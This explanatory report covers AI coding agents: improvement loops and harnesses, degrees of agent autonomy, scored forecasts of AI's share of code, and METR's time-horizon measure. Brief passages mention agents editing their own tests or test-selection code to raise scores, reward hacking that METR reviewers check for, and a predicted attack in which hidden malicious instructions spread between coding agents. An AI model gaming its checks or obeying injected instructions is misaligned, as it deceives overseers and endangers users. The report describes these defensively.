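# Short-horizon forecasts of AI-assisted software development and the limits on iterative code improvement

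## What does it mean for AI to improve a codebase repeatedly?

AI-assisted software development is the use of language models, AI systems that read and produce text, to write, test and revise computer programs. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, describe how these tools developed. Early ones finished the word or line a programmer was typing. From around 2018, TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, suggested whole functions. At the end of 2022, ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language. Systems such as Devin and Claude Code then began to run, fix and submit code as well as suggest it. Some of these systems now make one change after another with little human input.

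That raises the questions of how soon such tools will be widely used and do most of the work of software development, and what could slow them down when they work on the same program repeatedly. These questions need separate answers because a tool that makes one good change may still do badly at the hundredth in a row.

### A small program with two faults

Suppose a firm bills its customers with its own program. The program's codebase is all of its source code, tests and configuration (settings such as which database to use). The program works, but it has two faults. The monthly revenue report takes 40 seconds because the program fetches every invoice from the database separately. The program also has two copies of the function that calculates late fees (a function is a named block of code that does one job). Somebody copied it years ago, so one copy is in the code for invoices and the other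 is in the code for payment reminders. If the firm raises its late fee from 5% to 6%, a programmer has to remember to change both.

The test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the codebase and compare the output with a known right answer. One test might check that a customer with an overdue invoice of $200 and a 5% late fee owes $210. The suite covers only what someone wrote a test for, so if nobody wrote one for reminders, the second copy of the function can break and every test will still pass.

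A programmer who fixes either fault usually works on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. They review the "diff", the lines that the change adds and removes, before the change is "merged", or added to the main codebase.

Replacing the two late-fee functions with one is a refactoring, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines as a change to a program's internal structure that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Customers get the same bills as before, and removing duplication is a standard case, as InformIT's *Introduction to Refactoring to Patterns* explains. Speeding up the report is harder to classify, because the totals stay the same but anyone who runs it will notice the shorter wait. The Code Whisperer, a programming blog, describes a pedantic objection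 to Fowler's definition: almost any non-trivial change risks altering something that somebody could observe. People get around this by agreeing, mostly tacitly, on which behavior counts. An AI working alone has to judge that using only the tests, its instructions and whatever it can infer from the code.

The duplicated function is also an example of technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier. According to Agile Alliance's *What is Technical Debt?*, the programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the metaphor while building a financial application, to justify refactoring to his boss. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, illustrates it with a new feature that would take four days in a clean codebase but takes six in a messy one. The extra two days are the interest on the debt. If cleaning up would take five days, doing it first is slower for a single feature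 (nine days instead of six) but slightly faster for three similar features (17 days instead of 18).

Fowler adds that real teams can't measure these costs accurately, and that the debt metaphor fails in one respect. A bank charges interest as time passes, but messy code slows people down only when they have to work on it. Code that changes often slows them down repeatedly, and it also tends to get messier, since each careless change can add to the mess. This applies especially to files that an AI revises many times a day.

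### The model and its harness

A language model can't fix the billing program by itself. It takes in and produces text, keeps no memory between calls, and stops once it has answered, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to run the tests, but other software has to run them. That software, called the harness, gives the model tools, instructions and memory, and runs its steps. The model and harness together make a coding agent, which can read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results over many steps.

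Teaching slides from UT Austin trace a single step in a coding agent's work. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness checks whether its rules allow the request and, if so, passes the command to the operating system. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. The tests run, and their output ("2 failed, 14 passed") is added to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of another tool request. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka calls this a control loop around the model.

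Hugging Face uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" covers everything except the model. This broader sense is more useful for judging what an agent can do. Osmani (2026) also uses it in *Agent Harness Engineering*, where it includes prompts, tools, sandboxes (isolated places where code can run without doing damage) and procedures for recovering from errors. Two products with the same model can perform quite differently because their harnesses differ, so a forecast about models doesn't fully apply to agents.

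### The improvement loop

An improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI proposes a change to code, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the next round starts from the result. The checker can be tests, a benchmark score, a proof checker, another model or a human reviewer.

1. Choose a goal. The report should finish in under two seconds, with the same totals.
2. Propose a change. The agent reads the report's code, finds the thousands of separate fetches and replaces them with one large one.
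3. Run the checker. Here that is the test suite and then a timer. All the tests pass and the time falls from 40 seconds to nine.
4. Keep or discard. The change helped, so it stays, and the nine-second version is the new starting point.
5. Repeat. The agent next tries storing old totals so that the program needn't recompute them. The time falls to one second, but a test that enters a late payment now fails, because the stored total is out of date. The harness throws the change away and the third round starts from nine seconds again.

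The rule fits on one line. Write $c_t$ for the codebase after round $t$, $c'$ for the proposed version and $S$ for the score, with higher meaning better. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c' \text{ if } c' \text{ passes the tests and } S(c') > S(c_t), \text{ and otherwise } c_{t+1} = c_t.$$

So the score can't fall from one round to the next, as long as the measurement is reliable. If the timer varies by half a second, a change that did nothing will sometimes be accepted. Anything that $S$ and the tests leave out can still get worse. Suppose the agent's fourth proposal saves a second by pasting a third copy of the late-fee function into the report. The tests pass and the program runs faster, so the change stays. The program now has its best score so far, but the next change to late fees will be harder. We need experiments to find out how often checkers accept changes like this.

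A well-known, simple version of the loop is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It improves a short program that trains a small language model. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the training file, the model trains for exactly five minutes, and a script computes "validation bits per byte", which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The edit is kept if this score falls and reverted otherwise. That allows about 12 tries an hour, or 100 in a night. In Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, the human revises the written instructions and the agent revises the code.

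Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports an analyst's view that the design needs one file that the agent may edit, one objectively testable measure, and a fixed time for each attempt. Bibas (2026) notes that the data and evaluation code are in a separate file that the agent may not edit, so it can't raise its score by changing the test.

Karpathy thinks that a swarm of agents could work this way on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". The billing report's speed easily meets that condition, but no five-minute test can show whether the program will be pleasant to work on in two years.

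### Three degrees of self-direction

In the first degree, a person asks for each change. Someone at the billing firm types "make the revenue report faster", looks at the result and decides what to ask for next. The agent may do a lot of work on each request, but it doesn't choose the next one.

In the second, the agent chooses the changes and makes them unattended, though a person may still set the overall goal, as Karpathy did. In Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*, Ryan Salva of Google says the difference is whether the developer is at the laptop watching the changes or away and inspecting the output later. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes the most autonomous version, a system that finds problems, sends agents to fix them, merges their changes and undoes those that fail, while people set policy and audit afterwards. It also warns against "mistaking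 autonomy for abandonment".

Jha and colleagues divide the same range more finely, into six levels that run from autocomplete to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own. The levels differ in how much a person still approves. At the bottom, a person approves each suggestion, then each set of edits in the middle, then only the finished pull request, and at the top only the policies that govern the agent, plus exceptions. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same product can operate at several of them. The billing firm, for example, could approve every edit by day and let the same agent run unattended in the cloud at night.

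In the third degree, the agent changes its own harness, which doesn't fit well on a ladder of permissions. Ordinarily a person does this. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* describes a human who steers the agent by revising the harness whenever the same problem keeps coming up, and Osmani recommends much the same. For example, if the agent repeatedly fails to account for the late fees that payment reminders also charge, a programmer would ordinarily add a line to its instructions, but in the third degree the agent adds it. Arize's *What is a Harness* (2026) describes a mild form, in which the model writes its own "skills", reusable packages of instructions for a kind of task. In a stronger form, the agent would rewrite the code that manages its memory or the code that decides which tests to run. If it rewrote the test-selection code, the guarantee above would no longer hold, because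 $S$ would no longer stay the same from round to round.

None of this changes the model inside the agent. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means an AI that keeps improving the system it runs on, but people use the phrase loosely. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online guide, calls autoresearch a working instance of it. Kahn is more careful and says it wasn't quite that, since the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model. With any such system, it helps to check what the agent has permission to edit.

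### Forecasts that someone can score

A short-horizon forecast looks a few months to about three years ahead. The boundary is a convention, but it is sensible because forecasters can reason mostly from existing tools and measured trends over that span. The outcome also becomes known while the forecaster's method is still in use, so others can learn whether to trust that method.

A forecast can be checked only if it is definite enough. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". When Redwood Research tried to score this prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it first had to decide whether he meant Anthropic's code or everybody's, whether to count only merged code or also scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and how sure he was. It guessed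 that he would have given roughly a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six months. Commenters on *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread about the prediction, disagreed over whether lines of code were the right unit. One objected that a simple script can generate any number of lines.

To avoid these disputes, a forecast needs a measure, a population, a date, a data source and a probability. One example is a 40% probability that, by the end of 2027, at least half of the pull requests Google merges will have needed no human instruction after the first, according to Google's published figures. The probability lets people compare forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 65%, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave the actual outcome 35% and the second gave it 70%. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters often use, doubling the probability given to the actual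 outcome adds one bit to the score, so the second forecaster is one bit ahead.

### What "widely used" can mean

Many forecasters predict only that AI coding tools will be widely used, or will do most of the coding. There are at least four ways to measure how much of the coding AI does.

| Measure | What it counts | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers | People who use an AI tool at least as often as some threshold, from yearly to daily | How much of their work goes through it |
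| Share of firms | Firms that report any use, usually with large and small counting alike | Whether one employee uses it or all of them |
| Share of new code | Lines or changes that come from AI, out of everything new | Who steered and reviewed the work, and whether the code was worth having |
| Share of changes with no human steering | Pull requests that an agent carries from start to finish alone | How large or difficult the changes were |

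Companies measure AI's role in coding differently. Google's headline measure is the share of new code that AI generates and human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. That share can be high even if a person looks at all the code. Meta has set its teams targets for the share of code changes made with an agent's help and the share of engineers who use AI, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

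The four measures can diverge because they require different amounts of trust and effort. A developer can try a tool in an afternoon, but a firm that lets an agent merge changes to its billing program unsupervised has to accept that the program may send customers wrong bills. The share of developers will probably rise first and the share of unsteered changes last, though that order isn't certain. A few very large firms with many agents could produce most of the world's new code while most firms had no agents.

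Another weakness of the share of new code, as Redwood Research points out, is that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. If the billing firm's programmers keep writing 1,000 lines a week by hand while an agent adds 9,000 lines of charts that hardly anyone opens, AI writes 90% of the firm's new code, but the programmers still write as much by hand as before.

Even the strictest measure needs a threshold, and Google DeepMind counts a pull request as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. By that standard, 11.9% of its pull requests qualified as of September 2026, when AI was completing 91.3% of code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). A prediction that AI would be doing most of DeepMind's coding by that autumn would be clearly right or clearly wrong depending on which figure was used.

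## What was predicted about the use of AI coding tools, and what happened?

Several of the best-known predictions about AI coding tools were about the share of code AI would write, with figures of 10%, 90% and 95%. Checking them requires knowing how much code AI was writing when they came due, which nobody measures worldwide. The closest available data are an estimate for one programming language that ends in 2024 and a survey from mid-2026.

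### How much code AI writes

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to detect whether a person or an AI had written a function in the language Python. Their human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before AI could write usable code. To get matching AI examples, they used one language model to describe each human function in English and a second to write new code from the description. Given one function of each kind, the program picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time. They then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

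AI was writing 30.1% of the new or heavily changed Python functions from US developers by December 2024, up from 5% in 2022, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The share was between 21% and 25% in Germany, France and India, 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China. These figures cover only open-source projects, and they may be inaccurate for China, where many developers use a different code-hosting site, Gitee.

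Coding agents have spread widely since then. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. Its report, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. About nine in ten respondents were programmers or software engineers, and the rest had jobs such as data scientist or tester. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted the answers, partly to avoid giving too much weight to people who already knew its products.

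Developers also change tools quickly. JetBrains (2026) surveyed over 10,000 developers in January 2026 and found that 18% used Claude Code at work. By the summer, that share had risen to 39%, and the share using OpenAI's Codex had risen from 3% to 16%. GitHub Copilot, long the most popular tool, fell from 29% to 21% in a year.

Respondents to the summer survey also answered the question "What percentage of the code that you produced last month for work was …?" (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). They chose a separate range for each of three categories. The averages were about 47% for code that AI agents had fully generated, 38% for code respondents had written with some AI assistance, and 27% for code they had written with none.

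The three averages add up to 112%, mainly because JetBrains counts each answer as the midpoint of a range. For example, a developer whose code is 85% agents' work, 10% assisted and 5% manual would correctly choose 81–99%, 1–20% and 1–20%. JetBrains would count those answers as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which total 111%. Scaled to total 100%, the averages are roughly 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for manual code.

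Developers vary a lot around these averages. Agents write over 80% of the code for about 22% of developers, while JetBrains classes 23% as "manual coders", who write about three quarters of their code by hand. Agents write 54–55% of the code, on average, for people who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. C and C++ programmers write 38% of theirs without AI.

Two patterns in the 2024 data had reversed by 2026, so a forecast that the early leaders would stay ahead would have been wrong. Daniotti and colleagues found that newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced users for 28%, but in 2026 senior developers are more willing than juniors to leave code to agents. China had the lowest share of AI-written code of the six countries in 2024, but by 2026 developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as Europeans to have agents write over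 80% of their code. Some of the difference may arise because the 2024 data cover open-source Python and the 2026 data cover paid work in every language.

### What a share of code counts

The share of code written by AI depends first on whether it is measured against new code or all of a company's code. At LlamaCon, a Meta conference in April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written "20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", as GeekWire reported. (Repos, or repositories, are where a company stores its code.) Shibu (2025), in *AI Is Taking Over Coding at Microsoft, Google and Meta*, summarized this as about 30% of new code at Microsoft. If a company with ten million lines of human-written code adds a million lines in a year, and AI writes 30% of the new lines, AI has written less than 3% of the total. Nadella probably meant new code,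 since Microsoft had decades of human-written code in its repositories.

JetBrains averages over developers, which can give a different result from averaging over lines. Suppose one developer produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them with agents, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10% of them with agents. The two developers' average is 50%, but agents wrote 82% of the lines. If heavy users of agents produce more code than other people, as seems likely, AI's share of all new lines is higher than 47%.

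On the scaled JetBrains figures, AI's share of code is about 42% if only fully generated code counts, and 76% if code that a person wrote with AI help counts too.

None of these choices shows who made the decisions. Suppose a programmer at the billing firm asks an agent to raise the late fee to 6%. The agent changes the invoices but misses the payment reminders. The programmer points this out, and the agent's second attempt fixes the reminders but also recalculates last year's bills. The programmer tells it to leave old bills alone, and the third attempt is good enough to merge. AI has written 100% of the code, but the firm would have sent out wrong bills without the programmer. Programmers still often steer agents this way, and most of Google DeepMind's pull requests don't meet its standard for full autonomy.

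Writing code is also a small part of a developer's job. Forrester's *Predictions 2025* cites a 2024 survey in which developers said they spent about 24% of their time coding and the rest designing, writing tests, fixing bugs and meeting with people. If an AI did 90% of the coding and nothing else changed, it would free about 22% of a developer's time.

Dario Amodei, who made the most famous prediction of this kind, accepts much of this criticism. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, already "write" all software in a sense. Amodei agreed that lines of code were "a very weak criterion" and listed tougher ones. The milestones after 90% of the lines are AI writing all of the lines, completing 90% of engineers' tasks (including setting up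 computers, testing features and writing memos), completing all of today's tasks, and finally a 90% fall in demand for software engineers.

### Predictions about the share of code

The market research firm Forrester made one of the earliest numerical forecasts. In *Predictions 2023*, it said that "TuringBots", its name for AI that writes code, would "write 10% of worldwide code and tests" that year. It did not say how to measure this share. A year later, in *Predictions 2024*, Forrester judged that it had been "overly cautious", but it gave no measured share.

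The Python data suggests instead that Forrester's forecast was good or slightly too bold. The US share of functions written by AI rose from 5% in 2022 to about 30% in 2024, so it probably passed 10% during 2023. But at the end of 2024, a year after the forecast came due, the share was only 11.7% in the Chinese sample and 15.4% in the Russian one. The worldwide figure for 2023 may therefore have been close to 10%, or a little below it.

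Forrester predicted that AI coding tools would raise productivity across software development by 15% to 20% in 2024. Whether they did depends on the kind of productivity measured, which Forrester didn't specify. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI use at the US level of late 2024 raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 2.4%. They also cite field experiments in which commits rose by 13.6%, just below Forrester's range, and developers finished tasks 26% faster, above it.

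On March 10, 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he thought that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all" of it (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The latest dates for these predictions were September 2025 and March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

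Amodei told Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. It was wrong by a wide margin for developers in general. In the summer of 2026, at least eight months after the September 2025 deadline, agents were fully writing less than half of the average developer's code. The prediction was also wrong if measured by total lines of code, because AI could have written 90% of them only if the 22% of developers who rely most on agents had produced nearly all the world's code. The "essentially all" prediction failed too, though Amodei had hedged it. His point about programmers having to specify and judge the work has held up well.

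Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also marked Amodei's 90% prediction false, but for a different reason, calling it false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. That seems too harsh on this point. The share of lines was a poor thing to predict, but "writing 90 percent of the code" most naturally means lines.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made two predictions in the spring of 2025. Taylor quotes his guess that within 12 to 18 months "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI". "These efforts" meant Meta's own AI work, and Zuckerberg specifically excluded autocomplete. ITPro's *Developers will need to adapt* quotes him as saying at LlamaCon that in the next year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI". Buntz (2025), in *Microsoft CEO says AI now writes up to 30% of company code*, explains that this meant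 engineering work on future versions of Llama, Meta's language model.

Some press coverage left out Zuckerberg's qualifications. Shibu reported that AI would take over half of the whole company's software development within a year, without the "maybe" or any mention of Llama. Both of Zuckerberg's deadlines have passed (April 2026 for half, and October 2026 at the latest for most), but it is still hard to tell whether his predictions came true. The targets Meta set its teams, which TechSpot reported, wouldn't show what fraction of Llama's development AI had done. "Development" could also be measured in lines of code, tasks or hours.

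Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030 in an interview dated March 31, 2025 (20VC, *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World*, 2025). According to TechSpot, he also said that "authorship is still going to be human", because AI would only add another layer between a programmer's intention and the finished code. The forecast isn't due yet, but AI's share of new code at Google has risen from about 30% in April 2025 to 75%, so 95% no longer looks bold for a large technology company. Reaching 95% across all developers would still require a big change, because a quarter of the average developer's code involved no AI in mid-2026.

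### Predictions about what the tools can do

Some forecasters predicted test scores, which are easier to check. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 about how AI might develop, included a forecast that "mid-2025 agents will score 85%" on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark tests agents on fixing 500 software problems from real Python projects on GitHub. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), explained that "mid-2025" ran until the end of August.

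*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's authors, reports that the best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The record was 72% when they made the forecast, so it rose 2.5 points instead of the 13 they expected.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecast more favorably. It credited Opus 4.1 with 80% in August and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 82% on September 29, and concluded that the forecast was about a month late and three points too high. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a lower best score, 80.9%, at the end of December. The two assessments must have accepted different kinds of run. AI 2027's one-sentence forecast didn't specify which runs would count, so even a benchmark prediction can be off by five points or more depending on who scores it.

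Many other people made the same mistake about SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast was that a model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. Some reasoned that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is halfway solved, which was true here for a while but fails near the top. Other analyses suggest that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had ever tested had together solved only 87% of them, less than the forecasters expected from a single model.

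On the other four benchmarks, two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right and two were too low, by about 13 and 20 percentage points. The forecasters also badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times 12). Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple in a year, the high end of what many of them assumed, they would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

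AI 2027's predictions about coding tools were mostly accurate. It predicted that in 2025 coding agents would receive instructions in Slack or Teams, which are workplace chat programs, and make "substantial code changes on their own." AI Futures Project judges this fairly accurate, except that people didn't use agents much through those programs. It also judges that AI 2027 was broadly right to predict that agents would be unreliable, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected. Overall, it estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

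The scenario also predicted growth in the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability. The score for this prediction depends on which curve is used, because the published graph was drawn incorrectly. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central path of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

By 2026 some careful forecasters were instead underestimating AI capabilities. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR, an organization that tests AI models, would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and two doublings would give just under 20 hours. Some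 recent evidence suggested faster growth, so she chose a median of 24 hours. She gave 60% odds to a result between 15 hours and about 40 hours, her 20th and 80th percentiles.

In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra found it more convincing that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours. In March Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

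Going from about five hours to 24 in a year requires doubling roughly every five months, while going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires doubling about every three months and a week. The new guess is far above Cotra's old 80th percentile of 40 hours, but she had given a one-in-five chance to a result above that, so the revision alone doesn't show that she was badly calibrated. The forecast comes due on December 31, 2026, and METR may never be able to settle it precisely. Cotra warned in January that measuring even 24 hours accurately would require new tasks.

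In January 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison also predicted, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), that within a year "It will become undeniable that LLMs write good code" (LLMs are large language models). The prediction is hard to test because it gives no measure and someone could always deny the claim. The adoption figures count in its favor, since 90% of professional developers would be unlikely to use agents every week if the code were useless. Willison's own habits are also consistent with it. By April, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, he put the share of his code that he hadn't typed at about 95%.

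Another prediction soon turned out to be too cautious. Willison expected that within three years someone would build a new web browser mainly with AI, and that this would surprise nobody. He chose a browser because browsers are very complicated but have large, ready-made test suites that an agent can use to check its work. Nineteen days after posting the prediction, he reported that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days and 20,000 lines of code. He then raised his prediction for 2029 to a small team building a browser good enough for everyday use.

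Willison's one-year security predictions are harder to judge. He expected programmers to "solve" sandboxing. He also expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, meaning a serious attack after a long period in which risky habits had done no harm. In his worst case, a malicious instruction hidden in text would spread from one programmer's computer to another. He didn't say how much damage would count. He admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-making attack of this sort, and that none had happened yet.

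He predicted that within six years, by 2032, "Typing code by hand will go the way of punch cards". About one developer in five already uses AI help for all the code they write, according to JetBrains.

### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Due | Result so far | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: AI writes 10% of the world's code and tests | End of 2023 | Probably close | No stated measure |
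| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, false for developers generally | Too early on adoption, and vague about whose code |
| Zuckerberg: AI does half the development of Llama | April 2026 | Not clear | "Development" could mean several things |
| AI Futures Project: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.5% | Too early on capability |
| Epoch AI survey: $16 billion revenue for three AI companies | December 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low on adoption |
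| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon | December 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low on capability |
| Willison: a new browser built mainly with AI | January 2029 | Basic renderer in January 2026 | Probably too late on capability |
| Scott: AI generates 95% of code | 2030 | Not due | None yet |

The executives' predictions were mostly too early or too vague to score, but they aren't a fair sample of forecasts. Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect fast progress. These executives also sell or build the tools. Forecasters with no product to sell made errors in both directions.

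The underestimates of capability in early 2026 were largest for software that a machine can easily check. Willison's browser is one example, and Cotra mentions others, including a C compiler. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also revised its estimate of capability upward, but only for large tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts for automated coding earlier. Forecasters had lengthened their timelines after a disappointing 2025, then shortened them within months.

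People bought much more AI than the survey's forecasters expected, but they handed over less of their code to it than Amodei expected. Both can happen if many people start using a tool but most use it for only part of their work. In mid-2026, 90% of developers used agents every week, and agents fully wrote under half of the average developer's code.

Amodei and Patel disagree about why the rest of the world is so far behind Anthropic in using AI coding tools. Amodei blames the time it takes to adopt anything new. He said a single developer can start using Claude Code in minutes, but a large company has to get legal approval, change its security permissions and rewrite old software that the agent has to work with. Patel called this "cope". He argued that an AI can read all of a company's documents in minutes and doesn't need to be recruited, so if it could really do the job, companies should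 find it easier to take on than a new employee. On that view, slow adoption is a sign that the tools still lack something.

The survey data partly supports each of them. Developers in East Asia and Europe have broadly similar tools, yet 32–35% of the East Asians leave over 80% of their code to agents and only about 16% of the Europeans do. A lack of capability can't easily explain that gap, though developers in the two regions may do different kinds of work. The gap between programming languages fits Patel's view better. C and C++ are often used in operating systems, medical devices and other systems where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, so their programmers may have good reasons to keep writing more of the code themselves.

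## How fast is the length of software task that AI can finish growing?

The time horizon, the measure in Cotra's forecast, is probably the most quoted evidence on how quickly coding agents are improving. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge for any single step. METR found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so a model's ability can be expressed in hours of human work and tracked over time.

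### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them doing tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets a pass without doing what the task was meant to test.

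METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success, in the formula that METR (2026) uses, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of human time, which means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

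$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. It would have about a 75% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 30% chance of finishing a 48-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be 71 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. With a $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but headlines nearly always give the 50% one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

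The name "time horizon" misleads people. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always passes with tasks it always fails. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and got varying results on the rest from run to run. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do one each.

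METR times people who don't already know the project, so they take longer. At the billing firm, a programmer who knows about both late-fee functions might change them in ten minutes, while a freelancer might need an hour to discover that the second one exists. METR would call that a one-hour task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a contractor.

### The readings from 2019 to mid-2026

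In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the human times for these long tasks are mostly estimates.

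| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

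In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the table, only the Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction.

The doubling time for task length depends on where the trend line starts. Over the whole period, it is still about seven months, using METR's old measurements for three early models that it didn't re-test. For models released since 2023, it is 131 days, or a little over four months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For those released since 2024, it is 89 days.

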